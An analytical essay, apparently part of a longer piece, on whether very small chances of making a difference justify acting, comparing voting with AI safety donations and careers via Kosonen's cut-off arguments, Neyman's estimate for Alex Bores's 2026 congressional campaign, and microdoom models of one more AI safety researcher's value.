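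These cut-offs lead to very different conclusions about voting and about existential risk. The table's figures for donations come from Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023). Her estimate for AI safety assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years is 0.1%, and that spending $1 billion would reduce that chance by a hundredth. On these assumptions, $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion.

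| Action | Chance of making the difference | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign volunteer, Wiblin's highest figure | 1 in 100,000 | ignore | count | count |
| Average vote in 2008 | 1 in 60 million | ignore | ignore | count |
| Career against catastrophe, Wiblin's lowest figure | 1 in a billion | ignore | ignore | count |
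| $10,000 for AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | ignore | ignore | count |
| $10,000 for asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | ignore | ignore | ignore |

If Monton's cut-off is right, his view therefore doesn't undermine Wiblin's comparison, because even the donation to AI safety has a chance of success 200,000 times higher than that cut-off. Rejecting the career would require a cut-off much closer to Buffon's or Condorcet's, which would rule out voting as well.

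It is also unclear which probability to compare with the cut-off. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10, far above any of these figures. But a century has about 877,000 hours, so the chance that the catastrophe begins in any given hour averages about 1 in 9 million. Someone who ignored the risk in each hour separately would ignore the whole risk.

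Kosonen considers a better rule, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends. Human extinction would still count, because there is a substantial chance of a better future and also of a worse one, such as one with widespread suffering. But she points out in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that people who follow this rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

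### When everyone ignores the same small chance

In the same interview, Kosonen says that the strongest argument for ignoring existential risk concerns one person's chance of making a difference. She considers a donor with $10,000. There may be an AI catastrophe whatever the donor does, there may be none whatever the donor does, or the donation may make the difference. If the donor treats the 1 in 10 billion chance of making the difference as zero, the donation achieves nothing, and the donor should instead give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, where it would save about two lives.

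Kosonen shows that ignoring small differences in probability can lead to circular preferences. For example, a donor might start with a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and ignore any difference of less than two percentage points.

| Option | Chance of AI catastrophe | Lives saved now |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 5% | 2 |
| Mixed AI safety programme | 4% | 1 |
| Pure AI safety programme | 3% | 0 |

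The pure programme beats the malaria charity, because a difference of two points counts. The malaria charity beats the mixed programme, because the donor ignores the one-point difference and saving two lives is better than saving one. For the same reason, the mixed programme beats the pure one, so the donor's preferences form a circle. Comparing all three options at once avoids this and makes the malaria charity the best choice. But then the donor should choose the pure programme over the malaria charity only if the mixed programme isn't available, which makes little sense.

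A two-point cut-off is unrealistically high, as Kosonen says, but a much lower one leads to the same problem if the stakes are large enough.

Her other reply concerns acts that many people can perform. In her example, an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Say there are a million systems with a 1 in 200,000 chance each, and their crews ignore any chance below 1 in 100,000. If every crew fires, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. But each crew ignores its own chance and doesn't fire, to save a little effort, so the asteroid almost certainly hits.

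A crew that went by expected value would fire either way. If no other crew fires, its 1 in 200,000 chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 40,000 lives. If all the others fire, its shot matters only in the 0.7% of cases in which they all miss, but it is still worth about 270 lives. Someone who ignores chances below a cut-off needs another reason to fire. Monton already adds up the chances from similar choices that one person makes over a lifetime, and counts them if the total is large enough, which explains why people should wear seatbelts and look both ways before crossing the road. For his view to tell the crews to fire at the asteroid, he would also have to add up the chances from different people's choices.

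Kosonen argues that the case for ignoring existential risk fails whether or not people should add up their chances. If they should, $1 billion for AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which she considers too large to ignore. If they shouldn't, the rule of ignoring small chances lets the asteroid hit, so it isn't a good rule. Buffon would still ignore a chance of 1 in 100,000, but Kosonen's estimate is conservative. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a figure she takes from a survey of experts, rather than 0.1%, the same spending would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing one.

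A reader commenting on *Summary*, a digest of Kosonen's paper, doubted that people who judge acts by their consequences have a reason to add up chances like this. Since people can't choose what everyone else does, the reader saw no clear reason for them to care about more than the difference their own options make. Kosonen discusses several possible reasons, including that groups can have duties that their members share, but leaves open which is right. She also admits that it is unclear whose choices to include. Her reply is therefore not decisive, but the objection does little to help someone who wants to reject the career but still vote and take ordinary precautions. If voters count only the difference their own ballot makes, and apply Condorcet's cut-off to it, they have no reason to vote for the sake of the result.

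Adding up chances helps only if more people make success more likely. Kosonen imagines a huge number of people all meeting Pascal's mugger. Either he has magical powers or he doesn't, so even if everyone pays, the chance that anyone receives the promised reward is still minute. The asteroid crews, by contrast, have independent chances of success, and extra votes in a close race also add up, with ten votes worth about ten times as much as one. AI safety research could fit either pattern. A thousand researchers working on separate ideas have a better chance than one, but if they all share a false assumption, they will all fail.

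### Chances from data and chances from judgement

In a comment on Lewis's post, Chappell argued that a small probability is suspicious only if there is little evidence for it. He pointed out that voting can be worthwhile however small each voter's chance becomes, because the size of the electorate cancels out of the expected value. If good astronomical data showed that a new tracking programme had a 1 in a trillion chance of averting extinction, he would take that number at face value too. He would reserve the name "Pascalian" for probabilities that are more or less made up and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

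The chance of casting the decisive vote clearly passes this test, since both forecasts and counts of past elections support estimates of it. This evidence is good enough to show when an estimate is bad, as with the one for Brennan's imagined election.

There is no comparable record for careers spent preventing AI catastrophe. Nobody can count how many such catastrophes people have averted, and Wiblin's "order of magnitude or two" is a guess based on a comparison with a campaign volunteer. Lewis agreed that there is usually less evidence about existential risks, though he mentioned some rough guides, such as past pandemics and how often people who warned about a new technology have been right.

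He preferred to deal with the problem by lowering the number. Someone who finds the idea of AI catastrophe outlandish might cut the estimates by several orders of magnitude, but should then treat the result like any other probability. Suppose someone estimates their chance of averting a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, but thinks it 99% likely that the reasoning behind this estimate is worthless and the true chance is practically zero. Their overall estimate should then be 1 in 10 million, which is still within Wiblin's original range for a campaign volunteer.

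This works if the person can say roughly how little they trust the estimate, but often they can't. A reader of Wiblin's post pointed out that someone who guesses a nine-digit number at random knows that the chance of being right is one in a billion. With a claim about the world, the same reasoning gives only an upper limit, because the claim may depend on further guesses that nobody has noticed. *An epistemic defense of rounding down*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that when the evidence is too coarse to determine a very small probability, there is sometimes good reason to treat that probability as zero.

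The reader also worried that giving money to anyone who promises to avert a catastrophe would attract frauds, as well as sincere people with an inflated opinion of themselves. The reader suggested asking for evidence that an expert can easily provide and an impostor can't, such as achievements in mathematics or computer science. This evidence helps to show that an applicant is competent, but not how likely competent people are to succeed.

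Chappell's distinction is more useful than a fixed cut-off for comparing the two cases. It explains why a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an election deserves to be taken seriously, while the mugger's promise, with the same estimated chance, may not. Careers against AI catastrophe fall in between, because the people who estimate their value have more evidence than the mugger's word but much less than an election forecaster has.

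### Why a high risk is not enough

People who work on AI safety often answer the comparison with Pascal's mugging by saying that an AI catastrophe isn't improbable. Lewis himself wrote that the worry is unlikely to apply to efforts to reduce a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. In April 2026, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed this answer in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. He argued that what matters is the probability that a particular person averts an AI catastrophe, rather than the probability of the catastrophe itself, often called p(doom).

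In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is a "1 in a bajillion" chance that he is telling the truth, but he reminds you that the fate of 10 bajillion people is at stake. When you object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. But that 50% chance is no reason to hand over the wallet, since paying will almost certainly not change how the coin lands.

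The example shows why estimates of the risk can't replace estimates of a person's influence. If the risk is 50%, no one can reduce it by more than 50 percentage points, but a given person may not be able to reduce it at all.

Thornley nevertheless rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging, because he thinks a person's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough. The outcome is still uncertain, and he reckons his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from the heads of AI companies and from presidents, so they can influence the people in charge through a few other people.

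This is a reason to think the chance is better than the stranger's, but it doesn't show how much better. If influence has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through at each of four steps, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the top. At 1 in 100 per step, the chance falls to 1 in 100 million. In either case, the message must still change what the president or company head does, and that change must avert a catastrophe. The next sections cover attempts at more careful estimates.

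One reader replied that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what society should do. Citing it is a good answer for a government, because few people doubt that governments could greatly reduce a large risk if they tried. Thornley agreed, but said he had mostly heard it used to reassure individuals worried about their own careers. Another reader argued, much like Kosonen, that the worry about mugging disappears if many people's small contributions add up to a large reduction in risk.

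One reader asked whether voting or looking for a breakthrough in cancer treatment was a Pascal's mugging, and another answered that neither was a good analogy. The second reader argued that democracy works only if most people vote, so each voter helps to maintain it even when the result would have been the same. Someone else added that votes change the winner's margin, which may affect what politicians do. If these are the reasons why people approve of voting, their approval is little evidence of whether they accept acting on a tiny chance, which somewhat weakens Wiblin's appeal to it. These reasons don't affect his argument against people who vote to change the result.

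Another objection was that AI safety work has a small chance of causing a catastrophe as well as a small chance of averting one. Thornley agreed that people should take both into account. The reader who rejected the analogies also thought that cancer researchers were in a better position than people working on AI safety. Cancer research produces several meaningful advances every year, so a researcher at a leading institution has a decent chance of contributing to one. The reader wrote that in AI safety it is harder to make a difference and to find out whether one has.

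## Alex Bores's campaign for Congress: from votes to AI risk

Elections offer one way to estimate what a contribution to AI safety achieves, because forecasters can already estimate how much a few extra votes improve a candidate's chances. In October 2025 Eric Neyman, who had earlier estimated the value of a swing-state vote, applied this method to donations to Alex Bores's campaign for Congress. He then estimated how much a Bores victory would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe.

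Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, announced on 20 October 2025 that he was running for the US House of Representatives in New York's 12th district, which covers Midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026) reported in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* that Democrats there outnumber Republicans by more than six to one. The Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 would therefore in effect choose the next representative. Bores's main rivals were Micah Lasher, another Assembly member and a former aide to the retiring representative, Jerry Nadler, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy.

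Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which became state law in December 2025. It requires large AI developers to have a plan for preventing widespread harm (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*) and to report dangerous incidents to the state. In November 2025, a super PAC called Leading the Future made Bores its main target. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on an election but can't coordinate with a candidate. The group's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It favours rapid AI development and lighter regulation, under a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails" (Axios, 2026, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Bores argued that the race would show other politicians whether anyone could put checks on AI (Bores, 2026, *Alex Bores*).

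### What an extra vote costs

Neyman guessed that in a primary without much media attention, a campaign gains one vote for every extra $100 it spends on adverts and flyers. He tripled this to $300 for Bores's race, because New York advertising is expensive and because he expected the campaign to be well funded, which would make each extra dollar less useful. He based the $100 figure on numbers that experts mention casually and on his own sense of how campaigns work, and he told readers not to trust it very much.

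Michael Dickens, who checked Neyman's model, spent 15 minutes looking for published research on the cost of gaining a vote. Bombardini and Trebbi (2007) estimated $145 a vote, but for elections between 1990 and 2000. Gerber (2004) found one extra vote for every 12 households that received campaign mail, which implies a cost that Dickens found implausibly low. He kept the $300 estimate but gave it a wide range, with a 50% chance that the true cost lay between two figures, one ten times the other.

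Tom Smith, a volunteer for Bores, later pointed to Iowa's 2026 Democratic primary for the Senate. Josh Turek was about 15 points behind in the polls when a super PAC spent about $10 million supporting him, and he won by about 25 points. Smith estimates the money shifted the margin by 75,000 votes, or about $130 a vote, and rounds this up to $200 in case something else helped Turek. But this is a single race, and nobody knows how it would have gone without the money.

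| Race | Cost of one extra vote | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Typical primary | $100 | Neyman |
| Iowa Senate primary, 2026 | $130 to $200 | Smith |
| Bores's primary, in October 2025 | $300 | Neyman |
| Bores's primary, in April 2026 | $700 | Neyman |
| Bores's primary, in June 2026 | about $900 | Smith |
| Close general election for the House | $2,500 | Neyman |

The price in Bores's race rose because far more money came in than Neyman had expected, so the campaigns had already reached many of the most persuadable voters. General elections are more expensive because most people vote for the same party whatever adverts they see.

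Neyman counted early donations as worth more than the adverts they paid for. A candidate who raises a lot at the start looks like a possible winner, which attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. Political operatives had told him that early money was worth two to four times as much as late money. Because they have an interest in saying this, he chose the low end, counting donations before the end of 2025 at twice their value and those on launch day at two and a half times. He also took off 10% because giving Bores more money might provoke Leading the Future into spending more. Dickens thought this deduction too small, but had no evidence for a better one.

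### From votes to a chance of winning

To estimate what an extra vote would do, Neyman needed the chance that Bores would lose very narrowly. He began with a crude calculation, which assumed that the winner's margin was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points. That gave a 1 in 30 chance of a margin below one point. Bores was one of three known candidates, so he had a two-thirds chance of being in the top two, and then an even chance of finishing second. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 1 in 90 chance that he would lose by less than a point.

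A more careful version started from Neyman's guess that Lasher would get 35% of the vote, Bores 25%, the city councillor Erik Bottcher 15% and everyone else 25%, all with a lot of uncertainty. In this model, Bores lost by less than one percentage point 1.45% of the time. About 90,000 people had voted in each of the district's last three primaries, so 1,000 votes would be slightly more than one percentage point. The chance of Bores losing by fewer than 1,000 votes was therefore about 1.6%.

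One extra vote therefore had a 1 in 62,500 chance (1.6 × 10⁻⁵) of making Bores the winner, about 1.4 times the 1/n baseline.

| Step | Donation on launch day | Donation later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 votes | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of one percentage point, at 1.6 points per 1,000 votes | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| Adjusted for the extra value of early money | $75,000 | $95,000 |
| Adjusted for a stronger response from opponents | $85,000 | $105,000 |

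Only the turnout in this calculation comes directly from election data. The 1.6% rests on Neyman's guess about a contest eight months away, but evidence from other elections can show whether that guess is reasonable. Smith found that about 2% of primaries for open seats are decided by 100 votes or fewer. One of two front-runners would therefore have about a 1% chance of losing by that little, so each extra vote would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the result. That figure covers primaries of all sizes, and a vote should be less likely to decide a large one, so Neyman's 1 in 62,500 doesn't look too high.

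Turnout was less certain than three similar primaries might suggest. Only 45,000 people voted in the district's 2018 primary. More than 155,000 voted in the 2025 mayoral primary, according to Lange in *The Race at the Center of Everything*. If as many had voted in Bores's race, 1,000 votes would have been worth about 0.9 percentage points instead of 1.6.

Dickens accepted the model's structure but rebuilt it with a range of values for most of the inputs. He estimated that one percentage point would cost between $36,000 and $380,000 for a donation later in 2025, with a 50% chance that the true cost lay outside that range. He inferred that Neyman's equivalent range was $49,000 to $210,000. Most of the extra width in Dickens's range came from the cost of a vote.

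Another writer compared the estimate with prices on the betting market Kalshi. A month after the launch, its prices implied that Bores had a 10.5% chance of winning, about half of Neyman's 20%. The writer used the $1.2 million Bores had raised at the start to derive a "very, very, rough and optimistic" cost of $120,000 per percentage point. This assumes that Bores would have had almost no chance without the money. His price had been 8% before the $1.2 million came in, and a rise of 2.5 points would mean $480,000 per point. But neither figure is reliable, because people had staked only $48,000 in total and the price jumped to 44% and fell to 6% within about a day.

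In April 2026 Neyman revised his estimates in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. He gave Bores a 30% chance of winning, in line with the betting markets. The race had stayed close, which made each vote about 1.5 times as valuable as he had thought, but money was about 2.5 times less effective at winning votes. He estimated that $3,500, the most one person could give for the primary, would bring in about five votes and raise Bores's chances by slightly more than 0.01 percentage points. On launch day the same sum had raised his chances by about 0.04 points, mostly because a donation then also showed that the campaign was strong.

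By June, Smith thought that 250 votes were worth a percentage point, or 1 in 25,000 per vote. A good canvasser could win one vote every three hours by talking to people in the street, so a point would take about 750 hours. Neyman had expected a volunteer to need five to ten hours per vote.

A donor could also lose the chance of a government job, because political donations are public and Neyman thought that the federal government might refuse to hire people who had given to Democrats. For a technical AI safety researcher, he put the chance of losing a government job this way at 10%, the chance of wanting one at 5% to 10%, and the value of having that person in government at 1% to 3% of the value of electing Bores. At the top of these ranges, the expected loss is equivalent to lowering Bores's chance of winning by 0.03 percentage points, while a $7,000 donation on launch day (half of it reserved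 for the general election) raised it by about 0.08 points. He thought the decision to donate was a close call for people working on AI policy, who are more likely to want government jobs.

### From a seat in Congress to the risk of catastrophe

Neyman estimated that electing Bores would lower existential risk by about 1 in 5,000. He got there by multiplying four numbers:

- The risk is five percentage points lower if the US government generally makes wise decisions about AI than if it makes unwise ones.
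- Congress accounts for about 10% of what the government does about AI, weighted by importance.
- Having Bores as a member would make Congress about 2% better on AI.
- Half of Bores's influence would come from elsewhere, for example from a later job in the cabinet, so the total is doubled.

A reader restated the result as two basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and combined it with the cost of winning votes. If raising Bores's chances by one percentage point costs $85,000 to $105,000, lowering the risk by one basis point would cost $4 million to $5 million. The reader had seen $100 million per basis point described as the threshold for a good bet, so the donation looked excellent.

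For a single vote, the calculation is

1.6 × 10⁻⁵ × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹

or about 3 in a billion. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, one vote for Bores saves about 26 lives in expectation. The number is so large because 90,000 voters would be deciding something that affects everyone on Earth. In the earlier examples there were about three people for every voter, and here there are about 89,000.

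It is also three times Robert Wiblin's lowest estimate for a whole career spent trying to avert catastrophe. Perhaps this election was unusually valuable, but the two figures are guesses by different people, and nobody has tested either.

The four numbers can't be calculated from past elections, and Neyman presented them as his own views, which readers could replace with theirs. The 2% is the most doubtful. Congress has 535 members, so an equal share for one of them would be about 0.2%. Neyman chose a figure ten times higher because he thought Bores might be the only member who put AI safety first and knew much about it. He thought such a member could get money for safety research into a large spending bill, improve other people's AI bills, and perhaps sponsor a major one if the political mood changed. If Bores had only an ordinary member's influence, the whole estimate would be ten times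 smaller.

| Effect of a Bores victory on the risk | Effect of one vote for Bores | Launch-day cost of lowering the risk by one basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1 in 5,000 | lowers it by 1 in 310 million | $4.3 million |
| Lowers it by 1 in 50,000 | lowers it by 1 in 3.1 billion | $43 million |
| 60% chance of lowering it by 1 in 5,000, 40% chance of raising it by as much | lowers it by 1 in 1.6 billion | $21 million |
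| Raises it by 1 in 50,000 | raises it by 1 in 3.1 billion | the donation does harm |

Even with a tenth of the effect, the donation is still well below the reader's threshold of $100 million. But if the first three of Neyman's numbers are each three times too high, the result is 27 times too high and the donation no longer meets the threshold. Different assumptions can produce much larger gaps. Under Kosonen's cautious figures for AI safety spending, money is more than 2,000 times less effective than under Neyman's.

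Another reader questioned whether Bores would lower the risk, since he had written about winning the AI race and described safety as "the pro-innovation position". The reader's best hope was a ban on developing the most advanced AI until someone works out how to make it safe, and the reader worried that a congressman who favoured innovation might oppose a ban more firmly than the average Democrat. Someone else answered that regulation can help innovation, because companies racing each other may cause a disaster that sets back the whole industry, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power. The first reader still thought that Bores might be better than the average Democrat overall, if regulations short of a ban mattered more than a ban.

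But the value of electing Bores depends on who would win the seat instead. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and according to The Nation he had worked on a draft of it and had a similar platform on AI regulation. He also wanted a national moratorium on building data centres, which Bores had not called for. If Lasher would have voted the same way as Bores on nearly every AI bill, electing Bores mattered only because of the difference in effort and expertise the two would bring to those bills.

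In his April update, Neyman raised his estimate of the value of a Bores victory but did not quantify the increase. His contacts in Washington had told him that advisers were warning members of Congress not to support AI safety measures, in case Leading the Future attacked them too. He expected a Bores win to make the group look much less dangerous. He also thought the publicity had made it more likely that House Democrats would treat Bores as an expert on AI and that Bores would later hold higher office.

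### What the result can show

Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, with 98% of scanners reporting, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Schlossberg came third with 11%. At the turnout Neyman had expected, a four-point margin would be about 3,600 votes, so a thousand more votes for Bores would not have changed the result.

The defeat is only weak evidence about Bores's chances. A forecaster who gave him a 10% chance of winning thought a loss 90% likely, and one who gave him 30% thought it 70% likely, so the loss favours the first forecaster by 9 to 7. Some twenty to thirty similar races would be needed to favour either forecaster by about 20 to 1. Smith warned before the vote that people would judge the campaign's supporters by whether Bores won, although their work would be just as "wasted" if he won comfortably as if he lost badly.

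Bores did ten points better than Neyman had guessed in October, and Lasher four points better. Both results fit Neyman's model, but its forecast was so wide that any result for Bores from 12% to 38% would have been within one standard deviation.

The spending is better evidence of what a vote costs. Super PACs that favour AI safety rules, including one backed by the AI company Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war in a Manhattan*). The former mayor Michael Bloomberg also put $10 million behind Lasher. At $300 a vote, $19 million would have bought 63,000 votes, about twice as many as Bores would have received in an electorate of 90,000. Some of the two sides' spending probably cancelled out, but Neyman was right to raise his price per vote in April.

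The money spent against Bores may not even have hurt him. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of the seat. Neyman also believed the attacks had helped. But Smith met voters whom the adverts had turned against Bores. The news coverage may have won over more people than the adverts put off, but the final count doesn't separate the two effects.

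It is also unclear whether the defeat frightened other politicians. In the same week, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI transparency bill, won his race for the state senate. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), candidates were still not clearly winning or losing on AI alone by July, and Leading the Future had $31.5 million left to spend.

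After his victory, Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores, Rogelberg reported. If he does, supporters of that agenda lost less from Bores's defeat than Neyman's 1 in 5,000 implies. Lasher's record in Congress will help to show whether he keeps the pledge, but it won't show how much more Bores would have done or how much that would have changed the risk of a catastrophe.

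## One more AI safety researcher: estimates in millionths

Neyman could base the first half of his estimate on turnout figures and a forecast because a donation to Alex Bores worked through an election. There is no comparable data for a person who becomes an AI safety researcher, but several people have estimated the chance that one more researcher averts a catastrophe. The estimates are so small that some people give them in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill the 8 billion people alive today, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

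### A problem of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a co-author put an early calculator online. They thought few people could guess the chance directly, so the calculator asks for three other numbers:

- the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do
- the number of people who will be working on safety by the time such AI exists
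- the share of the bad scenarios that a community twice as large would avert

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, counts 1,000 people in the AI safety community, and thinks doubling that number would remove a tenth of the risk. Doubling the community then lowers the risk by one percentage point, an average of 10 microdooms (10 in a million) for each of the 1,000 newcomers. Early newcomers add more than late ones, though. If every doubling lowers the risk by the same amount, the first newcomer adds 0.01 × ln(1,001/1,000) / ln 2, or about 14 microdooms, which is a 1 in 69,000 chance of averting catastrophe.

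The reason for valuing every doubling equally comes from *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The article imagines a problem that stays unsolved until the total work on it reaches some threshold, D. With a problem like building an economical fusion reactor, people may not know even the order of magnitude of D. If x is the least work that could plausibly be enough and y is the most, the simplest assumption is that D is equally likely to lie in any doubling between them. Then

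chance of success by the time total work reaches z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose solving a safety problem could take anywhere from 100 to 1 million researcher-years. One more year of work makes the difference only if the amount needed lies between the total without that year and the total with it. If the total without it is 1,000 researcher-years, the chance is about 1 in 9,200, and if it is 10,000, about 1 in 92,000. This is much like the chance of a tie in an election, except that the uncertainty in an election is about the number of votes cast for each side rather than the number needed to win.

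If 10,000 years of work have already failed, the problem must need more than that, and the chance that the next year of work solves it rises to 1 in 46,000. All these figures assume that the problem has a solution. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that it has none should start with half the chance of success.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, makes the chance inversely proportional to all the work people will have done by the time the solution is needed. An extra researcher therefore counts for more if advanced AI comes soon, because others will have had less time to contribute. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues how much more work the problem would receive if AI came in 20 to 70 years instead of within 20, and the five answers ranged from 1.4 times as much to 30 times. With the median answers to all his questions, work aimed at early AI was about three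 times as valuable as work aimed at later AI. Using the lowest of those five answers instead of their median, with the other inputs unchanged, makes the early work less than half as valuable as the later work, and using the highest makes it ten times as valuable.

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that logarithmic returns follow from assuming that a problem stays equally tractable however much people have spent on it. AI safety is also a collection of problems. Cotton-Barratt discusses whole fields of research separately from single problems in *Areas of endeavour*.

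One reader complained that the calculator only replaced one confusing question with two others. The reply was that the new questions are also hard, but a reasonable range of answers is easier to give. The calculator's makers expected its result to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude. They suggested comparing it with 1 in 10 billion, roughly one person's equal share of humanity's influence over the future. If the estimate is far below that, the person could probably do more good in some other way. The estimate in the example above is about 140,000 times that share.

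*The impact you might have working on AI safety* describes a different calculator, based on when advanced AI will arrive and when researchers will know how to make it safe. The user also estimates their organisation's role and how much they help it. Finding the solution a day earlier matters only if AI arrives on that day. If there is a 2% chance that AI arrives during the last year before the solution, spread evenly over the year, and arriving then would be fatal, one day is worth about 55 microdooms. But few researchers could say whether their work will bring the solution forward by a day or by a minute.

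### The microdoom model

A simple model from 2023 assumes that 350 people work on AI safety and that the ideal number is 100,000. A field of the ideal size would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points, for example from 70% to 50%. With logarithmic returns, one more person adds

0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.2 × 0.00285 / 11.5 ≈ 0.0000496

or just under 50 microdooms (the model's author gives 49). That is a chance of about 1 in 20,000.

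In this model, every doubling of the field lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points. The model therefore implies that the first 350 people have already lowered it by 10.2 points, more than half the reduction that 100,000 people could achieve. This is a bold claim about a small, young field, and it depends entirely on the assumption that returns were logarithmic from the first researcher onwards.

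The ideal size is a guess, but raising it from 100,000 to 10 million only lowers the estimate from 50 microdooms to 35. The current size matters much more, because quadrupling it makes each additional person about a quarter as valuable.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the most detailed recent count, lists organisations one by one. It found about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The technical staff was growing by 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate, it had about 1,400 people by the end of 2026, and under the model one more person would avert 12 microdooms.

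The true number is probably higher. One reader pointed out that the list leaves out academics who work on safety without calling it that. It also includes only 25 people at OpenAI, while Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 200 there, even while complaining that the people keeping AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Publication counts support the same conclusion. Of 954 safety papers at major conferences in 2026, only 150 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. If the other authors publish at the same rate as those with known links, there are about 3,900 technical researchers, though many may work on safety only part of the time. *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes an estimate from 80,000 Hours that "a few thousand people" work on the most important risks. If the number is 3,000, one more person is worth about 6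 microdooms.

### Average and marginal contributions

The model's second version allows for large differences between researchers. It assumes that the 350 people have already lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them do nine-tenths of the work. The average contribution is 10 percentage points divided by 350, or 286 microdooms. The median researcher contributes only 31, and one who outperforms 90% of the field contributes 269, which is still below the average.

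Someone with no idea where they would rank can reasonably use the average, because they have a small chance of being an exceptional researcher. Once they have good evidence that they would be typical, they should use a number closer to 31.

But 286 microdooms is still the wrong estimate of what one more researcher adds. It divides the whole field's achievement by the number of people in it, and the field would have achieved most of that with one person fewer. A 2022 estimate had the same flaw. It divided a 10% chance that the field would avert a disaster by the expected number of researchers. A reader objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have, and the author added a correction.

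Suppose 10,000 people together lower the risk by 20 percentage points, an average of 20 microdooms per person. If returns are logarithmic, the first 5,000 people account for 18.5 of the 20 points, and the last person adds 0.2 / (10,000 × ln 10,000), or about 2 microdooms. With n people, the average is ln n times the marginal contribution, so the ratio between them rises slowly as the field grows. The table applies this to the 2023 model.

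| People in the field | Average per person | What one more person adds |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 291 microdooms | 50 microdooms |
| 1,100 | 111 | 16 |
| 1,400 | 90 | 12 |
| 3,000 | 46 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.2 |

In a third version of the model, growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. Each additional person lowers it by the same amount, 10 microdooms, whether they join early or late.

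### When returns rise

An extra person can also reduce the risk by more than the one before. Suppose a team needs 20 people to test a dangerous AI system properly, and a proper test lowers the risk by one percentage point. The first 19 people achieve nothing on their own, and the twentieth averts 10,000 microdooms. Someone who must commit before knowing how many others will join is in a voter's position. If the number of others is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 29, the chance that it is exactly 19 is 1 in 20, so joining averts 500 microdooms in expectation.

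*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a similar exception to logarithmic returns. If part of a task is routine and certain to take 1,000 units of work, the first 999 units have no chance of completing the task, however hard the rest is.

A commenter on the 2022 estimate thought this could be true of the whole field. A brilliant researcher working alone might have almost no chance of making AI safe, while a large organisation might well succeed. In a logarithmic model where each doubling of people adds only a tiny amount, even the large organisation is nearly useless, because a hundred times as many people is fewer than seven doublings.

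Hiring in 2026 suggests that the value of adding one more person depends on the job. Training programmes expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, more than the whole field's staff in the 2025 count, but organisations were short of senior managers and of experienced researchers to supervise the fellows. A good research manager might make several junior colleagues productive, while another junior researcher might mostly compete with the others for supervision. None of the models above distinguishes between these two roles.

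### The 2026 estimates

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania was choosing between AI safety and earning money to give away, and built a calculator with deliberately sceptical assumptions.

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | wrongly attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety |
| Effect of doubling all research to date | lowers the risk by a twentieth | a reader's comment on the 2022 estimate |
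| The newcomer's contribution | 1.7 researcher-years out of 15,000 | a study of output at Norwegian universities |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% | the student's judgement |

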